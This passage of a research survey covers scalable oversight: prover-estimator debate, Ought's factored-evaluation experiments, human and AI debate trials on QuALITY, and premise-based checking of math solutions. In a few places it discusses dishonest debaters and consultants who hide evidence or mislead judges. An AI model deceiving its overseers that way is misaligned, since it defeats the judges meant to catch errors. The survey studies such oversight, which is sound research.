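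According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, an honest prover can win under certain conditions, and a dishonest one gains little on average against an estimator that uses comparable computing power. The estimator's computing power stays comparable only when each claim has few subclaims, because the bound on its effort includes a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten.

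The honest prover must know the right answers to its own subclaims, and its argument must be stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. Formally, a split is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of having the wrong answer, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. (The original definition of stability led to an error in the main theorem, which a version from July 2026 corrects.)

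A proof that needs all 30 of its steps has a ρ of 30, because a 1% chance of error in each step can add up to a 30% chance of error in the conclusion. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug support it, the claim that a majority do has a ρ of 4, however many studies there are. The number of debates needed to train the systems grows roughly as ρ^*d* for an argument with *d* levels, compared with *q*^*d* for the older approach. With 99 studies and three levels, ρ^*d* is 64 and *q*^*d* is about 970,000. For a proof that needs every step, ρ equals *q*, so stability doesn't reduce the number of debates.

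If the prover has only an unstable argument, the protocol rejects it even if it is correct. The paper suggests handling mathematical claims separately, with proofs in Lean. Barnes commented that the 2025 version's definition of stability ruled out any proof that needs all its steps, and she did not think the protocol solved her original examples. Irving added that the two debaters must have similar abilities, because a stronger prover could hide things from the estimator.

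In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) explained that stable arguments always exist when there is enough independent evidence. They left open how often such evidence exists in practice and whether a human judge can tell that it is independent. The second question also arises with the inspection reports, because a judge who sees them one at a time cannot tell that some are duplicates.

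A newer protocol, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), lets the second debater either pick a subclaim to dispute or win the debate by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. Honesty is then the best strategy on every question, instead of only on average.

Suppose the first debater falsely claims that most papers in a field support some conclusion, and lists two-thirds of the field's papers as support. At least a quarter of the listed papers must not support the conclusion, and ten random checks will find one of these at least 94% of the time. If the debater instead lists 50 papers out of 99, a single wrong one is enough to make the claim false. Ten random checks would find it only 20% of the time, and the opponent would have to check all 50 to be sure.

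Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if its only access to human judgement is through the answers people give, with no information about how they reach them. Their theorem, like the one for prover-estimator debate, models the person as an oracle that answers any question in a single step, however much a real person would have to read first.

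## Experiments in which people judged one step without the rest

Ought's *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (January 2020) reports the most direct test of whether people can judge isolated steps. Participants judged single steps of short arguments about film reviews they had not read. The arguments were small enough for people to check every step, so nobody had to search for a hidden flaw, as they would in Barnes and Christiano's obfuscated arguments.

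### Claim trees about film reviews

For each trial, Ought picked a random film review by Roger Ebert. An expert, here meaning just someone who had read the whole review, wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." Some claims were true and others false, and the expert had to be at least 90% sure which. The expert then built a claim tree, an argument consisting of the main claim, the subclaims that support it and quotes from the review under each subclaim. Another expert tried to undermine each step with rebuttals, which could only be further quotes from the review.

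Each tree came in three versions. At depth 0, participants saw the main claim and nothing else. At depth 1, they saw the main claim with up to 200 characters of supporting quotes and 200 characters of rebuttals. At depth 2, the argument had subclaims, and different people judged different parts of it. Some saw one subclaim with its quotes and rebuttals. Others saw the main claim with up to 400 characters of subclaims and 200 of rebuttals, and Ought told them to assume that the subclaims were true. They therefore judged only whether the main claim followed, and did not have to vouch for its premises. (Even 400 characters is about 70 words, well past the size that Christiano thought probably unsafe for a low-bandwidth overseer.)

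At least four participants judged each step, and each answered with a probability. Ought combined their answers by taking a percentile. For example, the 25th percentile of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% is 17.5%. A step passed if the result was above a chosen threshold. Ought counted a claim as true only if every step in its tree passed. Ought calls this method factored evaluation.

The analysis covers 49 trees, 24 with true main claims and 25 with false ones. Participants made 2,722 judgments, 1,552 of them on the 207 steps at depth 2.

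### Results at each depth

Participants who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. Their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to guess, they judged 20 of 51 claims correctly. Any better performance at depths 1 and 2 had to come from the text shown at those depths.

| Depth | Average steps per tree | True claims accepted (recall) | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
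|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 of 25 (0.08) | 0 of 26 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 of 25 (0.36) | 2 of 26 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 10 of 24 (0.42) | 1 of 25 | 0.69 |

These counts come from Ought's table of classification results, where the figures for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 trees instead of 49.

The accuracies are probably too high. Ought chose the percentile and threshold for each depth after seeing the data, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping at least 80% of accepted claims true. Even at depth 0, where the judges had no evidence, this fitting raised accuracy about 4 percentage points above the 51% that rejecting every claim would score. Ought also published three other settings for depth 2, with accuracies of 67%, 59% and 55%.

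The 4-point difference in accuracy between depths 1 and 2 could easily be chance, because with about 50 trees each accuracy has a standard error of around 7 points. People who judged main claims at depth 2 also saw up to 600 characters, compared with 400 at depth 1, so even a clear difference could have come from the extra text instead of the extra steps.

Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and they tended to believe what they read. Their average estimate was usually above 50%, even for claims the experts considered false. The best setting at depth 2 compensated by being very strict. Under this setting, the 1st percentile of the judgments, which is almost the lowest when there are seven or eight, had to be above 23%. Each tree received about 32 judgments, and a single very low one was usually enough to reject the claim. This setting rejected 24 of the 25 false claims, but also 14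 of the 24 true ones.

A less extreme comparison, using the 25th percentile, suggests that judges did notice some bad steps. Nine of the 25 trees for false claims had at least one step that scored below 25%, compared with one of the 24 trees for true claims.

Requiring every step to pass rejects more true claims as arguments get longer. If a true claim with 4.2 steps passes 42% of the time, and its steps pass or fail independently, each step passes about 81% of the time. At that rate, a true claim with ten steps would pass only 12% of the time. Longer arguments would need more reliable judges or a looser rule, and a looser rule would let more false claims through.

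Wei Dai wrote that the results "do not seem very conclusive" in a comment on *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020), an announcement by one of the researchers. Ought had planned further experiments, but Dai could find no later update.

### Why the judges went wrong

Ought's analysis of the mistakes is more informative about context than the overall accuracy is. The analysis used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. By Ought's count, the judges accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones, although the accuracy it published for the same setting implies that they accepted eight false claims. Most of the 21 mistakes had several causes.

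In some cases, the judges lacked context. A quote *q* made a false claim *S* look likely, but the full text of the review *t* made it very unlikely:

P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, but P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1

One of the false claims was that a film "features a group of high-school activists". The expert supported it with two quotes, describing the activists as "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film as "a movie about slumming brats". Someone who sees only these words can reasonably picture teenagers. But the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, as various other remarks in the review make clear. For example, one of the activists has graduated from college.

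The rebutting expert had read those remarks but could not find a short quote that corrected the impression. Quoting the line about the graduate would have established only one person's age. In some trees, a quote of about 300 characters would have been enough, 100 more than the rules allowed. In others, the correcting material was spread across a review of up to 5,000 characters. Two steps that look equally simple can therefore differ more than tenfold in how much original text a judge needs.

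The judge might need much less text if the expert could summarize. "They are in their twenties, and one has finished college" takes fewer than 60 characters. But the judge would then have to trust the summary, or somebody else would have to check it against the review. Ought suggested allowing summaries and treating each rebuttal as a claim with its own quotes and rebuttals, but it had not tried this when it published the results.

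Ought wrote that many claims had this structure, but its table of causes lists ambiguous or figurative evidence as a cause for only three of the nine false claims that people accepted. All three also had other problems.

A more common mistake was to overlook a gap in the evidence, which contributed to eight of the nine. One false claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Its four supporting subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's political statements about Chinese history, emphasised its criticism of Chinese Communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. None of them showed that the reviewer was glad that the *political statement* was spreading, and in fact the reviewer cared about the film's artistic treatment of history.

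Here the judges had enough material to reject the step if they noticed that the conclusion went further than the premises. More of the review might have helped them notice this, but they did not need it. The rebutting expert could not help, because an expert cannot point out a gap in an argument by quoting a review.

Ought also blamed overly complex steps for eight of the nine false claims that got through. Some steps required judges to weigh quotes against rebuttals or consider fine points of wording. Dividing such steps further might help even if each judge saw no more text than before.

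Missing context was more often the cause when judges rejected true claims. For six of the 12, the evidence was too indirect or ambiguous for a small tree. Ought's example is a paragraph about a film whose heroine meets one unpleasant person after another, such as a stranger in a bar who gives away the plot of her book and a driver whose truck spews smoke. No single sentence reveals much about the film's quality, but the paragraph as a whole is favourable. Someone reading the full paragraph easily notices this, but a judge who sees only a few short quotes probably won't. Ought expected larger trees to help.

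Errors by the experts, such as making subclaims too specific, contributed to eight of the 12. Ought attributed nine of the 21 total mistakes at least partly to ambiguous or indirect evidence, and it listed another cause for all but one of those nine.

### The missing comparison

None of the participants who judged steps saw the whole review. Only the experts did, and they can't serve as a comparison group because their opinions defined which claims were true. The experiment therefore can't measure how much accuracy the judges lost because of missing context.

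Suppose another group had read all 5,000 characters and judged the same claims. If they had been right 95% of the time, the short extracts would probably explain most of the difference from Ought's 69%. If they had been right only 75% of the time, most of the errors would have had other causes. The second result is quite possible, because Ought concluded that in eight of the 21 mistakes, the main claim was not clearly true or not clearly false.

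The experts were also Ought employees who knew the purpose of the experiment. They wrote each main claim together with its argument, and Ought asked them to choose claims that suited a depth-2 tree. Harder claims, which need longer chains of inference, might have produced worse results. Many participants judged several steps from the same tree, which could have given them more context than intended. Ought tried to avoid this and excluded the judgments of people who reported it.

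### Programming in ten-minute turns

In Ought's earlier experiments, people produced work instead of checking it. From September to November 2018, programmers took turns on mathematical puzzles from the website Project Euler. Each person worked for ten minutes, then handed the code and a shared document of notes to somebody who had not seen the problem.

According to a progress report by Ought, 98 people signed up and took 281 ten-minute turns on 40 problems, about 47 hours in total. They solved four. One programmer working alone would have needed roughly 20 to 90 minutes per problem, so many of the chains were too short. Fifteen problems had fewer than five turns, or less than 50 minutes of work. Some participants could not have solved these problems alone, which makes it harder to attribute the failures to the handovers.

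In this experiment, people could see all the earlier work but often had no time to read it. One participant later recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the problem and the earlier attempts took the entire ten minutes. The same participant made good progress when an earlier player had set out a task that did not require understanding the full puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

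The longest chain had 41 players, who together spent nearly seven hours on one problem. They failed at least partly because of a single wrong line of code, which was still there at the end. To recognise the error, a player had to know both what the program was supposed to do and how it did it, and the ten minutes each player had were not enough to learn both. This was a kind of checking failure, although nobody had asked the players to check a particular line.

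In a parallel set of experiments that year, small teams split up reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. Participants generally had 90 seconds for each piece. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took the teams at least one to two hours. Ought decided that the time pressure was making people frantic and that limiting text instead, for example to 400 characters in and out of each piece, would be a better test. It used limits of this kind in its 2020 experiment.

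### Judges with extracts from a story

In some debate experiments, a person also judges a text from extracts that someone else chose. These experiments don't test single steps, because the person sees a whole debate and decides a whole question. But unlike Ought's experiment, some of them report results for people who saw different amounts of the text.

The three teams below used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long passages, mostly science fiction stories of around 5,000 words. For each question, they kept only the right answer and one tempting wrong answer.

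In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to look at the story a question was about. Some also received short extracts, and others received extracts and a written argument for each answer. The team's follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes for each answer and added counter-arguments.

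*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which the judges could not read the story. Two people who had read it, mostly experienced student debaters, argued for opposite answers. In each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotes that the software certified as genuine. The judge could ask questions and end the debate at any time. In a comparison called consultancy, the judge heard from only one expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

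In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues replaced the human debaters with AI models and limited each transcript to 900 words. Their judges also could not read the story, and software marked which quotes matched it.

| Experiment | Access to the story | Other material | Judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single turn | 90 seconds | none | 68% |
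| | 90 seconds | extracts | 73% |
| | 90 seconds | extracts and arguments | 72% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | up to 5 minutes | extracts | 75% |
| | up to 5 minutes | extracts, arguments and counter-arguments | 72% |
| Michael and colleagues | quotes only | one human consultant | 74% |
| | quotes only | human debate | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | none | none | 60% |
| | quotes only | one AI consultant | 78% |
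| | quotes only | AI debate | 88% |

The single-turn figures cover about half the questions, those whose wrong answer had misled hurried readers and was also the most tempting to careful readers. The two-turn figures come from rounds in which judges had only a weak incentive to abstain, and abstentions count as not correct in those figures.

In the single-turn experiment, extracts helped even though the judges already had the whole story, probably because they saved the judges time searching. Clicking an extract took the judge to that place in the story, and the median time to answer fell from 69 seconds to 54. The written arguments gave no further benefit.

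In a pilot for the two-turn experiment, 32 judges first answered from the extracts, in some cases with arguments, without seeing the story. They then answered again with up to five minutes to read it. Comparing their accuracy before and after would have helped measure the value of the missing text, but Parrish and colleagues published only how long the answers took. Among the better half of the judges, the median time was 73 seconds for the first answer and 117 seconds for the one with the story.

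#### How little of the story was enough

Michael and colleagues chose questions that careful readers had marked as needing more than one or two sentences of context. Even so, the human debates revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, or about 970 characters. The judges were right 84% of the time. The researchers estimated that the best achievable score was about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had doubtful answers.

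Khan and colleagues' results suggest an even smaller loss. Their judges scored 60% with only the question and the two answers, and 88% after reading a debate. In earlier research, people with access to the story scored 89% on hard QuALITY questions. The comparison is imperfect because those readers were different people answering a broader set of questions. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every careful reader had answered correctly, so they expected people with the full text to score above 89%.

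More quoted text did not necessarily produce better judgments. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, consultants revealed 1,600 characters, or 5.8% of the story, while debaters revealed 970, yet judges were less accurate with consultants. A dishonest consultant could give a judge several genuine quotes and leave out the one that mattered, whereas in a debate the opponent had a reason to supply it. Dishonest human consultants misled judges 40% of the time. Measuring required context by the number of characters alone would miss the effect of who chooses the quotes.

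Michael and colleagues separated missing evidence from inattention when they analyzed errors, much as Ought did. The judges got 24 debates wrong. In 11 of them, the honest debater did not present important evidence from the story. In nine, the judge overlooked a clear argument already in the transcript, and in six, the judge ended the debate after a single round. In 13 of the 25 consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. As in Ought's experiment, a mistake could have more than one cause.

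Judges did much better in these debates than in Ought's claim trees, and there are several possible reasons. A debater who saw a misleading quote about "kids" could explain the problem in plain words, while Ought's rebutting experts could only respond with quotes. In Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge could also ask how old the characters were. The debate judges also had an easier task, since they chose the better of two answers and a weak case for one counted in favour of the other, while Ought's judges had to decide whether a single claim was true.

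The judges in these debates also followed the whole exchange, so the experiments suggest that people can judge from small extracts of a source, but don't show that they can judge a step in isolation. Michael and colleagues' debates and consultancies averaged about 1,000 words. A judge who saw only one turn would have missed much of what made the quotes meaningful.

#### Harder questions

None of the three teams gave human judges both easy and hard questions while varying how much of the story they saw. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports results by difficulty, but its judge was a language model. With debate, the judge's accuracy was 82.5% on questions the researchers classed as easy and 65.7% on those they classed as hard. With a single consultant, it was 73.5% and 56.7%. Accuracy was 9 points higher with debate at both levels, but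 the judge still did much worse on hard questions.

This drop might mean that hard questions require more context, or that the model reasoned badly about the context it had. In a separate test, the judge was equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates, although the two-turn debates gave it more text. This is weak evidence against the idea that the judge had too little text, because the second turn may repeat what a debater has already said, and the test did not separate easy questions from hard ones.

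### Trials from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments with human judges mostly no longer hide a text from the judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged whether factual claims were true after three rounds with two AI debaters, who could cite reference sources. The judges could question either debater and saw the whole exchange.

The judges in Carro and colleagues' 2026 trial lacked background knowledge rather than context. There was no source text to hide from them, and the topics were scientific and technological developments that few people know about, such as mirror life. Their accuracy was 51% before reading one AI consultant's case and 49% after. The researchers also combined the opinions of several judges, as Ought had done. With weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, compared with 57.6% for judges deciding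 alone. Combining people's answers may therefore help when they have all read the same debate. Ought's problem was harder because nobody in its groups had seen enough to correct the others about the rest of the review.

*ARBOR* is the recent work closest to judging single steps. Its cards showed each flagged step with the neighbouring steps. The four annotators were researchers in language technology, so they had far more relevant background knowledge than Ought's participants. They agreed with the software's diagnosis on 110 of the 176 cards they could decide, or 63%. If the annotators were right, this figure measures how often the software was right. Nobody gave a second group the full chain of reasoning to test whether the verdicts would change.

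In a follow-up, one annotator judged whether each of 45 steps repeated earlier content. The surrounding steps may not be enough to judge this, because the original statement could be anywhere in the chain. The researchers therefore showed each step with the earlier one it restated, so the annotator did not have to search for it.

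## Counting the earlier statements each step depends on

Ought's judges and the debate judges saw quotes that somebody had chosen for them. In a mathematical solution, the context can be chosen more exactly, by finding the earlier statements that a step relies on and showing the checker only those. The number of these statements also roughly measures how much context the step requires, and a language model can count them across thousands of steps.

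### What belongs in a premise set

Mukherjee and colleagues define the premises of a step formally. Let s₁, s₂, … be the steps of a solution, and let F(s | P) equal 1 if the statements in P are enough to verify step s, and 0 if they are not. A set P of earlier steps is a premise set for step sᵢ if

F(sᵢ | P) = 1, and

F(sᵢ | P without sⱼ) = 0 for every sⱼ in P.

The first condition means that P is sufficient to verify the step. The second means that removing any one member of P makes the step impossible to verify.

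An example problem from *DAG-Math* (Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2025) is to count the whole numbers k from −300 to 300 for which exactly one real number x satisfies 2 log(x − 1) = log k. The table gives a solution close to the paper's, with Q standing for the question.

| Step | Statement | Premises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x is greater than 1, since log(x − 1) exists only then | Q |
| 2 | k is greater than 0, since log k exists only then | Q |
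| 3 | (x − 1)² = k | Q |
| 4 | x = 1 + √k or x = 1 − √k | 3 |
| 5 | 1 − √k is too small, so only 1 + √k remains | 1, 4 |
| 6 | Each k from 1 to 300 gives exactly one solution, so the answer is 300 | Q, 2, 5 |

To verify step 5, the checker needs step 4 for the two candidates and step 1 for the reason the smaller one fails. The checker does not need step 3, even though step 4 came from it.

The definition does not specify who is checking. A good mathematician could verify any line of this solution from the question alone by solving the problem again, so for that person no earlier step is necessary and every premise set is empty. In practice, Mukherjee and colleagues asked a model which earlier steps each step directly relies on, which depends more on the argument than on the reader. Their instructions also treated general mathematical principles as part of the question, so facts such as when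 a logarithm exists never add to the count.

### Checking a step against its premises alone

Mukherjee and colleagues use the term premise-augmented reasoning chain, or PARC, for a solution that lists each step's premises. To produce one, a language model reads the question, the solution so far and the next step, and lists that step's premises. The researchers also tried asking about every pair of steps separately, which takes 190 queries for a 20-step solution. On correct solutions to easy problems, GPT-4o then found 99% of the true premises, up from 94%. But only 75% of the premises it listed were true ones, down from 89%, because it began to include indirect premises. For step 5 above, an indirect premise would be step 3.

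The model then checks each step twice. One query contains only the step, and the model checks it for calculation mistakes. The other contains the question, the premises and the step, and the model checks whether the step follows if the premises are true.

Finally, a program follows the links between steps to find accumulation errors. Suppose a student forgets that x must be greater than 1 and writes, at step 5, that both candidates are solutions. The student then concludes that no value of k gives exactly one solution, so the answer is 0. This conclusion follows from the step before it and passes both queries, but the program relabels it as an accumulation error because one of its premises is wrong. The program uses the verdicts on earlier steps, so nobody has to reread the solution.

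False alarms spread the same way. If every step in a seven-step solution relies on the previous one, a single false alarm at a random position mislabels four of the seven steps on average.

### The experiment with four sets of problems

To test the method, Mukherjee and colleagues built a dataset called PERL. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, wrote solutions to problems from GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition problems) and two other collections, Orca-Math and MetaMathQA. From each collection, the researchers drew about 50 solutions with a correct final answer and 50 with a wrong one. GPT-4o then inserted errors into correct solutions and adjusted the later steps to match. The resulting dataset has 607 solutions.

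A stronger model, o1-preview, labelled the premises and errors. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples. They disagreed with the premises in four, usually because o1-preview had listed an unnecessary one, and with the error labels in five. Because the sample was small, the true rate of premise discrepancies could be anywhere from about 2% to 14%.

The table shows how accurately two models classified steps in solutions to MATH problems. "All" means the model saw every earlier step, and "premises" means it used the PARC method with premises it had found itself.

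| Solutions | GPT-4o, all | GPT-4o, premises | Llama 3.1 8B, all | Llama 3.1 8B, premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 98.6% | 91.8% | 90.6% | 51.0% |
| Wrong answer | 50.9% | 70.1% | 46.9% | 52.2% |
| Planted error | 68.4% | 76.7% | 60.3% | 59.8% |
| Published average | 66.5% | 76.5% | 60.2% | 54.9% |

GPT-4o improved by 10 points on the published average. That average evidently weights the three groups unequally, because their simple mean rose by 7 points, from 72.6% to 79.5%. Llama 3.1 8B got worse on MATH, where it misjudged about half the steps in correct solutions, but improved on the other three sets of problems.

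The two methods differed in more than how much context the model saw. The model that saw every earlier step had to choose among several labels in one query and was told to mark a step correct unless it found a specific error. The PARC method used two narrower queries and had the program identify accumulation errors.

On GSM8K solutions with wrong answers, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 13% to 45% on accumulation errors but only from 48% to 55% on other errors. Much of the improvement therefore came from tracking which premises were wrong, which a program could also do for a checker who reads everything.

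### Too much context and too little

Extra context might still hurt. Mukherjee and colleagues cite earlier research showing that irrelevant sentences made models worse at solving word problems. They also found that models given the whole solution so far tended to call steps correct. A wrong number that appears in three earlier lines can look well supported, even though all three repeat the same mistake.

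Solutions written by models often contain irrelevant lines. When Zhang and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on a 2025 competition, it reached the right answer in 52.4% of attempts, but only 17.0% of attempts reached the right answer using only steps that contributed to it. So about two-thirds of its right solutions included at least one irrelevant step.

Leaving out a premise has a more predictable effect. A checker who receives step 4 of the logarithm problem but not step 1 may reject step 5, even though it is valid, just as someone who has not seen line 1 of the √2 proof should reject its last line. The more premises a step has, the more likely it is that one will be missing. GPT-4o found 89.8% of the premises in MATH solutions. If it missed each one independently, it would find every premise for 81% of steps with two premises and 65% of steps with four.

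However, GPT-4o's omissions do not explain why it did worse on correct solutions. With o1-preview's premise lists instead of its own, it accurately classified 90.7% of the steps in correct MATH solutions, slightly fewer than before. Llama 3.1 8B scored 51.7%, almost the same as with its own lists. The stricter instructions, the spread of false alarms, or gaps in o1-preview's lists are more likely causes.

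A missing line can also make an invalid step look valid. The student who wrote that both candidates are solutions relied only on step 4, so a list of what the student used would leave out step 1, the one line that refutes the claim. The checker could still work out from the question that x must exceed 1, but the student failed to do this. To check a wrong step, a person may need different statements from the ones its author relied on.

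A later comparison suggests that the benefit of hiding context depends on the model. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, tested several methods on 400 GSM8K solutions in which people had marked the first error, if there was one. The table gives the share of correct solutions that each model accepted, then the share of flawed solutions in which it found the first error.

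| Model | Whole solution in one pass | PARC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 98% / 46% | 84% / 58% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 93% / 66% | 75% / 69% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% / 81% | 83% / 78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% / 69% | 89% / 64% |

The usual combined score for this test is the harmonic mean of the two figures. By that score, PARC beats the single-pass method with the smallest model (69 to 63), roughly ties it with DeepSeek, and trails it by about 5 points with the other two models. The single-pass results came from a public leaderboard, so the conditions may not match exactly. The single-pass method also lets the model see the steps after the one being checked.

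### Premises per step as problems get harder

Solutions in PERL average 7.3 steps and 11.3 premises, or about one and a half premises per step. These averages are only approximate because they cover 1,370 solutions, more than twice the 607 in the dataset that Mukherjee and colleagues describe. The longest chain of dependencies is about six steps, so most solutions are nearly a single chain of steps.

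The averages pool all four sets, so we can't tell from them whether MATH steps have more premises than GSM8K steps. Premises were harder for GPT-4o to identify in MATH, though. Its recall, the share of true premises it found, was 94% on GSM8K and 90% on MATH. Its precision, the share of the premises it listed that were real, dropped from 86% on GSM8K to 69% on MATH.

The most direct evidence on difficulty comes from Zhang and colleagues. They had two models, o4-mini and a large version of Qwen3, write 2,894 solutions as graphs in which each point is a statement and each arrow runs from a premise to a step that uses it. The problems were rated below 6 for difficulty in Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-style problems rated from 1 to 10. Every solution had to reach the right answer without unused steps. People inspected 50 graphs and approved 49.

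Harder problems had longer solutions, but the average number of premises per statement stayed around 1.3 at every difficulty level. The largest number of premises for any one step grew only slowly.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the graphs became sparser, which follows from the steady average. The density of a graph with N statements and E arrows is the share of possible arrows that it contains:

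density = 2E / (N(N − 1))

If E is 1.3 × N, the density is 2.6 / (N − 1), or 20% for 14 statements and 7% for 40. If each step instead depended on a tenth of the whole argument, the density would stay near 20% at any length. The falling density is therefore evidence that the number of statements each step depends on does not grow in proportion to the argument's length, at least for these problems.

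An average of 1.3 premises per statement somewhat understates the number behind each inference, because the average includes facts from the question, which have no premises. If 4 of a graph's 20 statements are such facts, an average of 1.3 premises per statement means about 1.6 per inference.

The format probably also helped keep the count low, because the models had to give each step a single conclusion, and this rule tends to split steps that have many premises. The steady average is good evidence that people or models can write solutions to these problems in small steps. It is weaker evidence about the steps authors write when nobody asks for small ones. The problems are also well below the level of research mathematics, and excluding the unsolved ones may have removed those whose steps need the most premises.

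Results from AIME 2025, an American high-school competition, include failed attempts. The table compares "clean" solutions, which reach the right answer with no unused steps, with wrong ones. The clean figure comes first in each cell.

| Model | Premises per statement | Most premises for one step | Most steps that use one statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3 / 1.5 | 3.3 / 4.6 | 3.6 / 8.6 |
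| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1.3 / 1.7 | 3.0 / 3.9 | 3.2 / 12.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.2 / 1.2 | 2.5 / 2.6 | 2.4 / 3.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.3 / 1.4 | 3.0 / 3.3 | 3.1 / 4.3 |
| Qwen3 30B | 1.3 / 1.5 | 2.9 / 3.4 | 3.0 / 5.5 |

Wrong solutions have slightly more premises per statement than correct ones. They probably come mostly from the harder problems, so the count may rise once a problem exceeds a model's ability. A muddled solution may also cite earlier lines it does not need. Even so, the step with the most premises in a wrong solution has fewer than five on average, which a person can read in a minute.

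### How far back the premises are

If 12 later steps use the same statement, at least one of them must come 12 or more lines after it. Zhang and colleagues found that the maximum number of later steps using one statement (the last column of the table) rises more sharply with difficulty than the number of premises does. The longest distances between a premise and its use must therefore grow too, even while the number of premises stays small.

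*Optimising Metamath Proofs for Human Working Memory* (Lindsay, Kaliszyk and Rizkallah, 2026) counts the lines from each premise to each step that uses it, then averages these distances. In the logarithm solution, the five links between numbered steps span 1, 4, 1, 4 and 1 lines, so the average is 2.2. Metamath, a system for formal proofs, requires an order that suits the computer, which can produce very long distances. In one proof from its main library, the first statement isn't used until 47 steps later.

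Reordering a proof can reduce how much a reader must remember at once without changing any step's premises. Suppose P, Q and "if Q, then (if P, then R)" are all true, and someone wants to prove R. If the proof states the premises first, the reader must remember all three before combining any. If the proof instead starts with Q and the long conditional, derives "if P, then R", and only then introduces P, the reader never has to remember more than two statements at once. Lindsay and colleagues use such counts as a stand-in for the effort of following a proof, but caution that the counts are only a proxy for memory load.

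As with the √2 proof, the order makes no difference to a checker who receives the premises on a card.

### Errors that become visible later

A premise set contains only earlier steps, but the most useful context may come after the step being checked. Wang and colleagues argue that a mistake can look plausible when it first appears and become noticeable only through its consequences. A checker who reads forwards and stops at the first suspicious line may then blame the wrong step.

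They describe each step with two yes-or-no values. One records whether the question and the earlier steps support it, and the other records whether it provides a valid basis for the next step. They prove that no rule using only the first value can always detect steps that are supported but don't provide a valid basis for the next step. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because two solutions can agree on every first value and differ on a second value. The proof does not show how often real mistakes have this form.

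In principle, later steps cannot affect whether an inference is valid. The student's claim that both candidates are solutions was wrong before the student drew any conclusion from it, and a perfect checker would reject it from the right earlier lines alone. Later steps help checkers who overlook things, and they can also clarify what a step means. If a solution says a pump moves "5 litres" and the next line multiplies this by a number of hours, the checker learns that the writer meant 5 litres per hour.

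In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) describe a real case in which a later result revealed a mistake. A model doing arithmetic digit by digit borrowed from the thousands column and forgot to reduce that digit. Later it got a "digit" of 10, which is impossible, and went back several times to change its earlier work. Anyone who saw the 10 would know an earlier step was wrong, but the forgotten borrow itself was easy to miss.

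Wang and colleagues turned their idea into a method called PRO. A model judges each step from what precedes it, then judges whether the step fits the next one. If the two judgments conflict, either step could be wrong, so the model divides both into smaller parts and checks again. It then names up to five steps that might contain the original mistake, rewrites each one, and tests whether the rewrite removes the conflict.

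With Qwen2.5 32B, PRO found the first error in 68.1% of flawed GSM8K solutions. Removing the comparison with the next step lowered this to 58.9%. PRO's advantage over GoV, a method that works only forwards, was smaller, at 0 to 6 points across the four models. On medical reasoning, PRO's advantage with Qwen2.5 32B was 12 points, but it accepted only 71% of the correct solutions, compared with 82% for GoV.

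Wang and colleagues also varied difficulty, using an arithmetic task with adjustable depth. At the shallowest setting, GoV was slightly more accurate than PRO (99.4% to 98.4%). At the deepest, both were much less accurate, but PRO led 56.5% to 46.6%. This fits the idea that later context becomes more valuable as chains get longer. The overall decline does not show that each step required more context, because a longer chain also gives the checker more chances to make a mistake.

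If people benefit in the same way, they could need to read only a little more, because PRO's look-ahead uses only the question, the step and the next step. But choosing among the possible sources of the mistake requires the whole solution.

### What a list of premises leaves out

The checkers in all these comparisons were language models. Counting premises also ignores the background knowledge a checker needs. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model must calculate how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. It writes that the launch was in 1992, then subtracts 1992 from 2025. The claim about 1992 has no premises in the solution, so its count is zero, but a checker must know or look up the actual launch year, 1990, to reject it.

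Chen and colleagues built a tool that finds the premises of each step with the method of Mukherjee and colleagues, then translates the step and its premises into formulas. A logic program tests whether the step follows. The program has almost no background knowledge, so it reports an error for any small leap or unstated assumption. A separate part of the tool looks up factual claims on the web and reports an error when it finds no sources or conflicting ones.

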